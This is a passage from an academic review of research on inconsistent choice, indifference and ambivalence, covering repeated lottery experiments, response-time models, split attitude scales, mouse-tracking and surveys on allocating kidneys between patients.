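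A passing mood or a forgotten answer does not easily explain why students switch within seconds on a question they know is the same. At the end, the researchers asked students who had switched when a question was repeated in a row to explain why. Two assistants classified the replies and agreed on 52 of them. Of these 52 students, 41 (79%) said that they had switched deliberately, six that they had changed their minds, and only one that the options were equally good. About 70% of the deliberate switchers mentioned hedging, diversification or how risky the options were. One student wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try".

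Agranov and Ortoleva found the same behaviour outside gambling. They asked 57 students three times in a row to choose between two ways of dividing money among themselves and two other people. The first gave each person $13. The second gave the student $17, one of the others $27 and the remaining person $1. The first division is equal, while the second gives the student more and has a larger total, and 42% of the students switched between them. In a choice between payments at different dates, 34% of another group switched. Half of a third group switched on a hard lottery question with stakes ten times as high.

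Agranov and Ortoleva doubt that indifference explains this, because exact indifference should be rare and should arise only between options with very similar expected utilities. Like Mandler's similar argument, theirs doesn't count against near-equality. A deliberate switch also doesn't show how a person ranks the options, since Ella and Una could both decide to alternate. Better evidence against indifference comes from repeating each question once more with the option of a coin toss for one token, when 29% of students paid for the coin at least once.

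### Closeness in value

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) accept that people sometimes randomise on purpose but attribute most inconsistency to strength of preference, the size of the difference in utility between two options. People's valuations are noisy, and the smaller the difference, the more often the noise reverses the choice.

Agranov and Ortoleva had rejected this explanation because students switched more on hard questions even after allowing for differences in expected utility. But the average payoffs differed by at most 7.25 tokens in their hard questions and by at least 15 in their easy ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that being "hard" was therefore almost the same as being close in value, so a statistical analysis that included both could not separate their effects.

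In a new experiment, the researchers gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of lotteries, including 30 designed mainly to fill this gap. Each pair appeared four times, mixed in with the others. The researchers estimated each student's utility function from 20 other pairs, so that they did not measure strength of preference from the choices they wanted to explain. Students switched on about half of the hard pairs, 16% of the new ones and 1.5% of the easy ones. The further apart two lotteries were in estimated utility, the more consistently students chose between them.

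The experiment also compared each student's inconsistency with her wish to randomise. For every pair, she chose one of five urns, each holding four balls. The balls stood for the two lotteries in proportions of 4:0, 3:1, 2:2, 1:3 or 0:4, and a random draw would decide which lottery she got. Any split she could have produced in four repetitions was thus available as an urn. Counting each student's answers to each pair as one case, the results were:

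| Four repeated choices | Chose a mixed urn | Chose an urn with one lottery only |
|---|---|---|
| Same lottery every time | 581 | 2,514 |
| Both lotteries at least once | 364 | 352 |

Inconsistent choice and the wish to randomise evidently often occur separately. Students wanted a mixture in 945 cases, and in 581 of these (61%) they had chosen the same lottery all four times. They had switched in 716 cases, and in 352 of these (49%) they turned down a mixture.

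Alós-Ferrer and colleagues emphasise that the mixed urn matched the earlier split exactly in only 15% of the 945 cases. However, students did not know in the first part that they would see each pair four times, so even perfect randomisers would match only about 40% of the time. Someone who wants an even mixture and tosses a mental coin each time will choose each lottery exactly twice in 37.5% of cases. For a 3:1 mixture, the corresponding figure is 42%. The observed 15% is still far below both figures.

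Students chose mixed urns more often for pairs on which they had switched (51% of cases) than for other pairs (19%). Alós-Ferrer and colleagues attribute both the switching and the choice of mixed urns to lotteries being close in value, which lets noise reverse more choices and makes leaving the decision to chance more attractive.

A later experiment helps to explain why Agranov and Ortoleva's students gave such different reasons. It used the seven pairs that those students had seen repeated in a row, but spread the repetitions out. The 221 participants switched on 32% of pairs. They took a coin toss 12% of the time when it was free and 4.5% when it cost between 10p and 50p. Afterwards, 198 of them said they had noticed the repetitions, and 84% of these said they had tried to be consistent. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that telling students the same question was about to appear three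 times may have encouraged them to vary their answers. People can switch on purpose when the repetitions come in a row, but most seem not to intend the reversals that occur when the repetitions are far apart.

Closeness in value cannot fully explain switching either. One pair offered a choice between 103 and 98 tokens, both for certain. The 5-token difference is smaller than in most of the hard pairs, yet only four of the 103 students in Zurich ever switched on it. The Bradley–Terry model would predict much more switching. Shubatt and Yang's measure explains the result because this pair involves no tradeoff.

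These results don't rule out incomparability either. The researchers fitted a complete utility function to each student, so two lotteries the student could not rank would probably appear close in value. They say that incomplete preferences would explain their findings only if people had more trouble ranking options near the point of indifference. Una meets this condition. She can rank law and music once the raise for law is large enough, so her choices would also become more consistent as the gap in value grew.

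### What response times add

People also tend to answer more slowly when two options are close in value. Models of evidence accumulation explain slowness and inconsistency together. In the drift-diffusion model, as Agranov and Ortoleva set it out, a person choosing between p and q keeps a running total of evidence, X, which starts at zero and changes at each step:

X(t) = X(t − 1) + α(u(p) − u(q)) + ε(t).

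Here α is a constant between 0 and 1, and ε is random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. She chooses p when the total reaches a threshold k, and q when it falls to −k. Let v stand for α(u(p) − u(q)), the average push towards p at each step. If evidence arrives continuously instead of in steps, she chooses p with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2kv), which is the Bradley–Terry curve with a score difference of 2kv. Her average decision time is (k/v) tanh(kv), or k² when v is zero. For example:

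| Push towards p (v) | Threshold (k) | Chance of choosing p | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 88% | 76 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 99.8% | 33 |
| 0 | 3 | 50% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 98% | 193 |

With the threshold fixed at 10, a slow answer is a sign that the options are close in value. This helps when a researcher can ask a question only once, because a slow answer of "law" suggests a weaker preference than a quick one. The students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment behaved as the model predicts. The first time they saw a question, they took a median of 10 seconds if it was hard and 4 seconds if it was easy.

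The last two rows show how response times can mislead if the threshold varies. A woman choosing between two identical kettles may need very little evidence to pick one, so she answers quickly even though they are equal. If she had to decide which of two patients should receive a kidney, she might want much more evidence, and would then answer slowly but almost always the same way. Strong reasons on both sides could slow her down even if one option were better by her own standards. None of these experiments varied the strength of the conflict while holding the difference in value fixed, so we cannot tell whether a long response time was caused by strong conflict or by a small difference in value.

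Response times are more informative about switches between consecutive repetitions. On the second and third repetitions of a hard question, the students took a median of 2 seconds, about as long as they needed to move the mouse. Agranov and Ortoleva infer that the students were not weighing the lotteries again. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that people speed up as a task becomes familiar, and that the brain may still sample fresh evidence each time. It may, but 2 seconds is little time to do so, and a plan to vary the answers seems a better explanation of most of these switches.

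Practice also changes what a quick answer means. In the first round of Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, people took about as long to postpone (21.6 seconds) as to choose a lottery (20.6 seconds). By the last round they postponed in 5.6 seconds and chose in 8.2, apparently because they recognised the menus that had given them trouble. Dohmen and Gerasimou nevertheless used speed to sort the 65 people whose choices fitted both a stable ranking and random utility. They classed the 40 faster people as more likely to have a stable ranking and the 25 slower people as more likely to have a changing one. The dividing line was the median time of only 15 other people. Also, someone who has given up comparing two lotteries can be as quick as someone who knows which she prefers.

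## Measuring ambivalence separately from neutrality

A person's choices and response times reveal little about how strongly she feels. Psychologists who study attitudes ask about this directly, often with a scale that runs from "very negative" through a neutral midpoint to "very positive". Schneider and Schwarz (2017), in *Mixed feelings*, use a slice of pecan pie to show that the midpoint is ambiguous. A neutral person, who has no feelings about the pie, ticks the middle of the scale. An ambivalent person, who loves the taste but hates the thought of the calories, may also tick the middle to reflect both feelings.

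Surveys have this problem too. In 2017 a large European survey asked people whether their view of robots was very positive, fairly positive, fairly negative or very negative, and how comfortable they would be with robots doing various jobs. As *Let’s not be indifferent about robots* points out, the average attitude was close to the midpoint, which could mean that people cared little about robots or that they had strong feelings both ways. It could also mean that some people liked robots and others disliked them.

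Experimenters who need neutral material can be misled in the same way. Many use the International Affective Picture System, a standard set of pictures that earlier participants rated from negative to positive. Schneider and Schwarz report that when researchers asked about positive and negative reactions separately, people had both kinds of reaction to supposedly neutral pictures.

### Two scales instead of one

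In 1972 the psychologist Kalman Kaplan split the attitude scale in two. Newby-Clark, McGregor and Zanna (2002), in *Thinking and Caring About Cognitive Inconsistency*, used his method to study attitudes to capital punishment. They asked people to consider only its favourable aspects and rate how favourable their evaluation was, from "not at all" to "extremely". They then asked about the unfavourable aspects in the same way. Someone with no feelings about the subject gives two low ratings, while an ambivalent person gives two high ones.

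Cacioppo and Berntson (1994), in *Relationship Between Attitudes and Evaluative Space*, provided a theory to go with the method. They argued that separate processes produce positive and negative evaluations, so an attitude is a point on a plane rather than on a line. A person is indifferent when both processes are weakly active and ambivalent when both are strongly active. The two can move in opposite directions, as when a voter comes to like a politician less and dislike him more, but they can also rise or fall together. If the voter's liking and disliking both rise by two points, her position on a like–dislike scale stays the same, although she now feels more strongly.

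Behaviour hides this second dimension. Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson (1999) point out that physical limits push behaviour towards one pole or the other, since nobody can walk towards something and away from it at once. A person can still evaluate the same thing both positively and negatively at the same time.

Researchers usually combine the two ratings into one score. Priester and Petty (1996), in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, compared several ways of doing so. Kaplan added the ratings and subtracted the difference between them, which comes to twice the lower rating. Thompson, Zanna and Griffin proposed another formula in 1995:

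ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|,

where P is the positive rating and N the negative one. The average measures how strong the feelings are, and subtracting the difference lowers the score when one feeling outweighs the other. On scales from 0 (no feeling) to 4 (very strong), three people might score as follows:

| Positive rating | Negative rating | Kaplan's score | Thompson, Zanna and Griffin's score |
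|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 |

Both formulas give the highest score to the person with two strong feelings. Kaplan's gives the same score to someone who barely cares and someone who is strongly in favour with a slight reservation, whereas the later formula gives them different scores.

A person with a low score on the later formula may not be neutral. Ratings of 4 and 2 give a score of 1, the same as ratings of 1 and 1. Ratings of 3 and 1 give a score of 0, the same as no feelings. A researcher has to go back to the two ratings to find the neutral people.

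A large collection of picture ratings shows how easily this goes wrong. Hahn, Buttlar and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database*, had 3,232 people rate pictures on sliders from 0 to 100. For four kinds of food, the average results were:

| Food | Negative-to-positive scale | Positive rating | Negative rating | Ambivalence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
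| Fruit | 71.4 | 77.5 | 25.6 | −11.9 |
| Starchy foods such as bread | 66.2 | 73.1 | 31.0 | 0.4 |
| Sweets | 66.3 | 73.6 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| Meat | 39.2 | 48.7 | 59.5 | 6.5 |

Bread and sweets score about the same on the ordinary scale, but on the separate scales people rate the bad side of sweets higher. Hahn and colleagues call the starchy foods neutral because they score close to zero, but people who rate the good side of bread at 73 out of 100 are not indifferent to it. In an earlier experiment on ambivalence, Iris Schneider and others used bread as an example of a food that people feel only one way about.

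The scores in the table are averages of individual scores. Applying the formula to the average ratings for meat would give about 43 instead of 6.5. Averaging the ratings first can make a group look ambivalent when its members simply disagree. Suppose a vegetarian gives steak a positive rating of 0 and a negative rating of 100, and a meat eater does the reverse. Their average ratings are 50 and 50, which gives a score of 50, even though each person's own score is −50.

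The formula can also mislead when nearly everyone likes the thing being rated. If the positive rating is always the higher one, the score equals (3N − P)/2, so it rises mainly because people dislike the thing more. A finding that ambivalent people are less satisfied might then show only that people who dislike the thing more are less satisfied. *Ambivalence versus Valence* raises the problem of samples with mostly positive attitudes, and recommends entering the two ratings separately in a regression instead of combining them.

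### Opposed evaluations and the feeling of being torn

A person who rates something high on both the positive and negative scales holds opposed evaluations of it but may not feel torn. Priester and Petty measured the feeling by asking 323 students how conflicted, mixed and indecisive their reactions were to six or seven things, including abortion, their mothers and neutral-toned wall paint. The students also rated their positive and negative reactions on separate scales, about half an hour earlier or later. Felt ambivalence correlated at 0.44 with the Thompson, Zanna and Griffin score, close to the 0.40 that Thompson and colleagues had found in their own data. The score thus accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in how torn people say they feel.

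Some of the remaining variation probably has nothing to do with opposed feelings. Among students who had no opposing reactions, those with weaker reactions reported feeling more ambivalent (a correlation of −0.22). Priester and Petty suggest that someone who knows one good thing about an object may fear that there are bad things she has not heard of. If so, a person can report feeling undecided because she knows little about the object, and a researcher who relied on her report would mistake ignorance for ambivalence.

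Newby-Clark and colleagues studied why opposed evaluations do not always feel uncomfortable. They telephoned 198 students and asked about capital punishment and abortion. To measure felt ambivalence, they asked how far the students agreed with statements about having strong mixed emotions and feeling torn. Its correlation with the ambivalence calculated from separate favourable and unfavourable questions was only 0.18 for capital punishment and 0.39 for abortion. The correlation was stronger among students who answered both kinds of question quickly. People seem to feel torn mainly when both sides come to mind together.

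An experiment with 154 women supports this explanation. The women rated the good and bad sides of abortion, and some weeks later half of them gave their ratings again and copied them onto two more forms, supposedly for other researchers. This repetition was meant to bring both sides readily to mind. Among women who disliked being inconsistent, measured ambivalence strongly predicted felt ambivalence if they had copied the forms (standardised slope 0.77) but hardly predicted it if they had not (0.05). Among women who did not mind inconsistency, copying made no difference.

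A person can therefore hold strong opposed views and answer calmly, because she thinks of only one side at a time. She might say "for" after reading about a murder and "against" after reading about a wrongful conviction, without feeling torn either time. The experiment also suggests that split scales can change what they measure, since asking about both sides just before a choice may make the choice feel harder.

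### Tracking the movement of a mouse

People may not notice their mixed feelings or may prefer not to admit them, and some exaggerate them on controversial subjects to make a good impression. In *The path of ambivalence*, Schneider, van Harreveld and colleagues (2015) therefore looked for signs of conflict that do not depend on self-report. Students clicked a button at the bottom of a screen to see a word such as "abortion" or "sunshine", then moved the mouse to "positive" or "negative" in the top corners. The researchers measured how far the cursor strayed from a straight line to the chosen answer, towards the other one.

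They compared things that people tend to have mixed feelings about with things that people mostly like or mostly dislike. The effect size in the table is the average difference in straying between the two kinds of item, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across students:

| Students | Items with mixed feelings | Average straying, mixed | Average straying, one-sided | Effect size |
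|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Words such as "abortion" and "euthanasia" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 38 | Pictures of foods such as hamburgers and chocolate | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 45 | Words of both kinds | 0.48 | 0.19 | 1.24 |

If the differences are normally distributed, these effect sizes mean that about 81%, 68% and 89% of students strayed further on the ambivalent items. But how far a student strayed was a poor predictor of how torn she said she felt. In the first study, straying did not correlate with any of the self-report measures. Its correlation with felt ambivalence was 0.40 in the second study and 0.34 in the third. Straying was not closely related to response times either, so slow answers to ambivalent items may have causes besides the pull of the opposite answer.

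None of the three studies tested neutral items, which left open another explanation for the curves. Someone with no opinion of a toaster who has to call it positive or negative might also waver, because neither answer fits. Schneider (2021) announced a further experiment and explained that if the paths for neutral and ambivalent items were the same, the method might be tracking difficulty or uncertainty instead of ambivalence.

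In that experiment, which Schneider and Mattes report in *Mix is different from nix*, 250 people classified neutral, ambivalent and one-sided items as positive or negative. The paths for ambivalent and neutral items were distinctly different, so movement can separate the two even when participants have only two possible answers. But a difference across many trials is not enough to diagnose one person's hesitation over one item, and the weak correlations in the earlier studies are a reason for caution.

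### Whether ambivalent people change their answers

Ambivalence should make a person's evaluations less stable if her attention shifts between the good side and the bad side. Suppose her overall evaluation is wP − (1 − w)N, where w is the share of her attention that the good side gets, and that w is 0.4 on some days and 0.6 on others:

| Positive rating | Negative rating | Evaluation when w = 0.4 | Evaluation when w = 0.6 |
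|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | +1.0 | +2.0 |

The nearly neutral person and the ambivalent person both switch between "bad" and "good" when forced to choose, but the ambivalent person's ratings on a graded scale vary four times as widely. Repeated ratings would therefore distinguish them better than repeated forced choices.

There is some evidence that mixed feelings produce such swings. Schneider and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people moved a cursor for two minutes, bringing it closer to a target when they felt more positive about a particular person and further away when they felt more negative. Those with mixed feelings changed position more often, and they did not settle down over time.

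In 2016, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol reported that ambivalence and certainty interact in predicting how stable an attitude will be over longer periods. Predicting whether someone will change her mind therefore requires knowing how certain she is as well as how ambivalent. The two are distinct because, as Schneider and Schwarz note, a person can be very confident of both her opposed evaluations. Both findings concern opinions of a single person or subject, so they do not show how much of the switching between lotteries in repeated-choice experiments comes from ambivalence.

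### From one object to a choice between two

A person can like each of two options without reservation and still find it painful to choose. Suppose the woman deciding between law and music gives each career a positive rating of 4 and a negative rating of 0. Her ambivalence score for each is 2 − 4 = −2, the lowest possible on these scales. Her ratings show no sign of conflict because the pain comes from having to give up one career. Likewise, the mother in *Sophie's Choice* need not have mixed feelings about either child.

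People can also be ambivalent about options and still choose between them easily. A dieter may be very ambivalent about hamburgers, but once she has decided to eat one, she has no trouble choosing the cheaper of two identical hamburgers, because her mixed feelings apply equally to both.

The best-known experiments on conflict between options are by Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*. In one of them, people imagined that they were thinking of buying a compact disc player and passed a shop with a one-day sale. They could buy a player or wait until they had learned more about the various models. Different groups saw different offers:

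| On offer | Bought the Sony | Bought the Aiwa | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular Sony for $99 | 66% | – | 34% |
| The same Sony, and a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| The same Sony, and an inferior Aiwa for $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

The Sony was cheaper, but the good Aiwa was a better machine. More people waited when they could buy either one than when only the Sony was on sale. This is inconsistent, because someone who would rather buy the Sony than wait should not decide to wait just because the shop also has an Aiwa. The inferior Aiwa did not have this effect, which suggests that people waited because of the trade-off, not because there was a second player.

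Shoppers may also postpone buying because a second bargain leads them to expect more bargains elsewhere, which would be a good reason to keep looking. Dhar (1997) attributes postponement to people's uncertainty about small differences in how attractive the options are. In that study, the size of the difference had less effect on postponement once people had practised trading the options off against money. This suggests that people postponed at least partly because they had not yet worked out their preferences, rather than because they could never have ranked the options.

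Later work has also complicated the result. Daniel Mochon found in 2013 that people could be less willing to buy a product when it was offered alone than when it appeared beside a competitor, apparently because they wanted something to compare it with. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (2022) revisited the link between conflict and postponement, including the comparison with a single option. That comparison is less convincing because adding a good Aiwa changes both the number of players and what shoppers know about the market. Comparing the good Aiwa with the inferior one keeps the number at two, but an inferior machine at a higher price also makes the Sony look like a bargain.

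It may matter whether the options differ in their good features or their bad ones. Two flats might both be noisy, while one has a garden and the other a sea view. Or both might be central, while one is damp and the other dark. In five studies, *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* found that hurrying people made them less likely to postpone a choice when conflict was high, but not when it was low. The effect appeared when the options shared bad features and differed in good ones, but not when they shared good features and differed in bad ones. Time pressure therefore seems more likely to get people to decide when the conflict is between good features, although people can face either kind of choice without feeling torn about either flat on its own.

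In *Torn Between Self and Others*, Frank, Dorrough and Schneider try to connect the two lines of research by using mouse-tracking to study people who must choose between helping others and avoiding a cost to themselves. Neither choice can satisfy both motives. But a curved cursor path would need careful interpretation. The cursor might drift towards the rejected option because the options are close in value, even if little is at stake.

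Researchers could measure ambivalence more directly by applying split scales to the choice itself, asking how strong the reasons are for taking A over B and then, separately, how strong the reasons are for taking B over A. The woman choosing between two kettles would give two low ratings, and Sartre's student would give two high ones. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, make the same distinction with a model that keeps the reasons for each side separate. They contrast a runaway trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag with one that will hit either a person's mother or 1,000 strangers. Two high ratings would not show whether the student's duties are equally strong or incomparable, because he could give each of them a 4 in either case.

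## Moral surveys that offer a coin flip

Surveys about moral choices usually describe two options and record which one each person picks, but seldom ask how strong the reasons are on each side. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) added a third answer. They asked people online which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants knew each patient's age, number of dependent children and drinking habits before the diagnosis, and that the patient who missed out would probably die within a year. Two groups saw the same 15 pairs of patients. One group of 60 people had to name a patient, while the other group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin".

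### How to count a coin flip

The second group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or about 30%. An analyst who wants to know which patient the group favoured can either drop these answers or count each as half a vote for each patient, which assumes that people who flip have no preference and would otherwise have picked at random. The results below add up the votes over all 15 pairs. The "majority patient" is the one who got more votes in a pair, and was the same in both groups for every pair.

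| Group and method of counting | Votes for the majority patient | Votes for the other patient | Majority patient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | 83.4% |
| Could flip, flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 88.7% |
| Could flip, flips split equally | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% |

If the people who flipped would otherwise have picked at random, the share in the forced group should have been about 77%. It was 6 points higher. The people who flipped would not have voted like everyone else either, because then dropping their answers would not have changed the share.

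The same figures give a rough idea of how the people who flipped would have voted. The estimate assumes that the two groups were alike, and that anyone who named a patient when a flip was available would have named the same one under forced choice. In the group with the coin, 62.5% of all answers named the majority patient. About 71% of the flips would have had to become votes for that patient to bring the share up to 83.4%.

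McElfresh and colleagues found both differences significant at the 1% level, but their test treats every vote as independent even though each person cast 15. Looking at one question at a time avoids this problem. On one question, 54 of the 60 people in the forced group (90%) chose the same patient. In the group that could flip a coin, 35 of 62 people flipped, and splitting those flips evenly between the two patients would give that patient only 64% of the votes. On another question, splitting the flips gives the majority patient 71%, compared with 63% in the forced group, a difference within sampling error. So the flips may well have stood for random votes on the second question, but almost certainly did not on the first.

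McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Incomparability and conflict cannot easily explain this, because nothing favours the heavier drinker. People may think that one drink is too trivial to decide who lives, much as the mother in *Sophie's Choice* would refuse to let $100 decide between her children, and consider it only when they have to choose. If so, they see the two patients' claims as equal, and the forced vote is lopsided because they share a tie-breaker. The experiment therefore refutes the idea that everyone who flips a coin would otherwise vote at random, but someone who flips may still be indifferent.

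### Five rules for flipping

In a second study, 132 people who could flip a coin and another 132 who could not each judged 40 pairs of patients with randomly generated features. McElfresh and colleagues assumed that each person gives a patient a value u, a weighted sum of the patient's age, drinking and dependents. They compared five rules for when a person flips, each with a threshold λ. In the table, uₙ is the part of u that comes from feature n. The last column covers the 106 people who flipped at least once.

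| Rule | When the person flips | Formula | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | The patients are about equally good | −λ ≤ u(A) − u(B) ≤ λ | 29 |
| Large difference | One patient is much better | u(A) − u(B) ≥ λ or u(B) − u(A) ≥ λ | 11 |
| Both bad | Neither patient is a good candidate | u(A) ≤ λ and u(B) ≤ λ | 8 |
| Both good | Both patients are good candidates | u(A) ≥ λ and u(B) ≥ λ | 22 |
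| No dominance | Neither patient is better by more than λ on every feature | uₙ(A) − uₙ(B) ≤ λ for some n, and uₙ(B) − uₙ(A) ≤ λ for some n | 0 |

A neural network was the best fit for another 30 people, but it doesn't explain why they chose the coin flip. A standard logit model was the best fit for five people, and random answering was the best fit for one.

Nobody follows such a rule exactly, so the model gives each possible answer a score S and adds random noise. The chance of answer r is then

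P(r) = e^(Sᵣ) / (e^(S_A) + e^(S_B) + e^(S_flip)).

Under the small-difference rule, S_A is u(A) − u(B), S_B is u(B) − u(A), and S_flip is the threshold λ. With λ = 1, a person flips the coin 58% of the time when the patients are equally good. If A is better by 2, she flips 27% of the time, chooses A 72% and chooses B about 1%.

McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people flip for different reasons, and not only when two patients are nearly equal. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for which rule any one person follows. The researchers tested each rule on 20 of a person's answers that they had not used to fit it. For the median person, the average probability (geometric mean) of the actual answers was about 44% under the both-good rule, 43% under the small-difference rule and 39% under the no-dominance rule. Guessing among three answers would give 33%. A gap of one percentage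 point makes a set of 20 answers only about one and a half times as likely under one rule as under the other. The two leading rules also overlap, because two patients who are both near the top of the scale cannot be far apart.

The researchers limited the weight on each feature to between −1 and 1, which may also have affected the ranking. Under the two difference rules, the gap between S_A and S_B is twice the gap in value, whereas under the both-good and both-bad rules it equals the gap in value. The difference rules could therefore better describe people who respond strongly to the features, whatever their reasons for flipping the coin.

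The researchers also fitted the rules to the group that could not flip, assuming that a person who wants to flip either picks at random or reconsiders the pair until she settles on a patient. The small-difference rule was best for 26 of these 132 people and the large-difference rule for 31, and the two rules had the same median fit. The rules make opposite predictions about when a person would like to flip, so her forced choices evidently provide very little evidence of when she would.

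The failure of the no-dominance rule is weak evidence against conflict as a cause of indecision. At a threshold of zero, the rule has a person choose a patient outright only if that patient is better on all three features. If everyone favours younger patients, lighter drinkers and people with more dependents, only about 13% of random pairs meet this condition. A person following the rule would flip a coin between a 30-year-old father of two who has three drinks and a childless 68-year-old who has two. A negative threshold makes the rule less strict, but the result still depends only on the feature on which each patient compares worst. In a more realistic model of conflict, a person would weigh each patient's advantages over the other and flip when both patients had large ones. The both-good rule is arguably closer to this, since two young parents each have a strong claim to the kidney.

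McElfresh and colleagues assume that people can always rank the patients by value, so none of the rules represents incomparability as a relation between the patients. They treat Chang's parity as a difference too small to produce a preference. But parity is distinct from near-equality, so a good fit for the small-difference rule is not evidence of parity.

The answer "flip a coin" is ambiguous because a coin flip is also a way of allocating the kidney. It gives both patients an even chance, and a person may prefer that to choosing either of them herself. McElfresh and colleagues acknowledge that people may flip because it seems fair, or to avoid a difficult decision and responsibility for it, and they cite research in which people said they did not want to play God. Someone with these motives may have a complete ranking with the lottery at the top, like the receivers in the ultimatum game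 who may have wanted a measured punishment. This might explain why the large-difference rule, which McElfresh and colleagues found counter-intuitive, fitted 11 people best. Those people may have been willing to let a small difference settle the matter, but not to decide that a 65-year-old must die because he is old. A survey with separate answers for "their claims are equal", "I cannot compare their claims" and "chance should decide" would let people say which they meant.

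### The same patients over two weeks

A coin flip records hesitation on one occasion, but not whether the person would answer differently next week. To test this, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with no option to flip a coin. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, sometimes with the patients' sides swapped and their features reordered.

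In the second of their two studies, each repeated pair appeared twice per session, and the analysis covers 52 people. They chose between patients who differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents and their time on the waiting list. On three uncontroversial pairs, more than 99% of answers favoured the same patient and average choice consistency was between 99.0% and 99.6%. The other three pairs gave different results:

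| Controversial pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average choice consistency | Average time for a person's usual answer | Average time for her other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

In the first study, which had 19 people and simpler patients, consistency was also about 99% on the uncontroversial pairs and between 90% and 95% on the others.

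People who answered at random with even odds would have an average consistency of about 59% over 20 repetitions, because few would split their answers exactly evenly. In the second study, only three or four people had a consistency below 60% on each controversial pair, while between 15 and 23 never changed their answer. Most of the others had a usual answer and occasionally departed from it. The nearly even split on pair 2 therefore came mainly from disagreement between people rather than from individual indecision.

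Slips of the finger probably explain few of the departures, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. Haste is also a poor explanation, because people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones.

Boerstler and colleagues found more support for the idea that people switch when a decision is close. They used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature, then used those weights to calculate a score for every patient. On the controversial pairs, people were more consistent when the two scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). The researchers inferred difficulty from how close the estimated scores were, since nobody told them which pairs were difficult. The result is also partly circular, because a person's repeated answers helped to determine the scores. If someone switches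 often on a pair, the model tends to give the two patients closer scores.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), avoids this circularity by estimating people's weights only from pairs that were not repeated. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They still switched answers more often when a pair's scores were close. On average, they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less so when the features were evenly divided.

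Inconsistency seems to depend on whether some differences favour one patient and some the other, rather than on the number of differences. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, one uncontroversial pair differed on the same five features as the three controversial pairs, yet its consistency was 99.0%. Near-equality, incomparability and conflict could all produce this pattern. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person may be indifferent between patients with similar scores, and can then choose either without changing how she decides.

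They also looked for such changes by fitting a separate model to each session. Models of the same person from two sessions agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. When the researchers simulated someone who applied one rule perfectly, the models agreed on 89%. They take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people changed how they made decisions. But the simulated person never made a mistake, and a real person with fixed weights who made some random errors would also fall short of 89%.

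In *Moral Change or Noise?*, agreement between sessions fell as the time between them grew. Random errors alone should not cause this, so some people probably changed how they decided. Some came to rely on fewer features, and they may have done so because they had considered what matters or because they wanted to get through 60 pairs more quickly.

### What people say while deciding

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about three pairs of patients. Two of the pairs had produced many reversals in work by Boerstler and colleagues. In one of these, patient A would gain 10 years of life and had a dependent, while patient B would gain 20 years and had none. Twelve people chose A and eight chose B.

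One participant, in "a spot of indecisiveness", went with the number of years and chose B. Another thought that "the positives and negatives cancel each other out" and picked the patient who had waited longer. A third chose A because ten years could see a child through to adulthood, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

The first participant had trouble deciding, but as with Swindell's Mr. X, we can't tell why from the remark. The second sounds close to indifferent, with waiting time as a tie-breaker. The third resembles Swindell's John, who has decided but is still torn. An ordinary survey would have recorded only "A" or "B" for each.

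People also simplified the choices. One participant set aside work hours and time on the waiting list, and found the other repeated pair easy because all the remaining features favoured A. Another gave A three points and B two on the same pair, then gave more weight to dependents and years of life. Whether a pair involves a conflict depends on which features a person counts, and this can change during the conversation.

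Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about which features matter. Two did so when the interviewer asked them why a patient's dependents were relevant. Another had said that a patient's ability to work should not count, then began to treat it as a sign of quality of life. If someone like this repeated a survey the following week, she might reverse several answers, although each would fit what she thought at the time.

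Six participants expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some wanted to know more about the patients. Keswani and colleagues point out that people may fill in missing details differently on different occasions. Someone who imagines young children on Monday and teenagers on Friday could give the kidney to a different patient each time.

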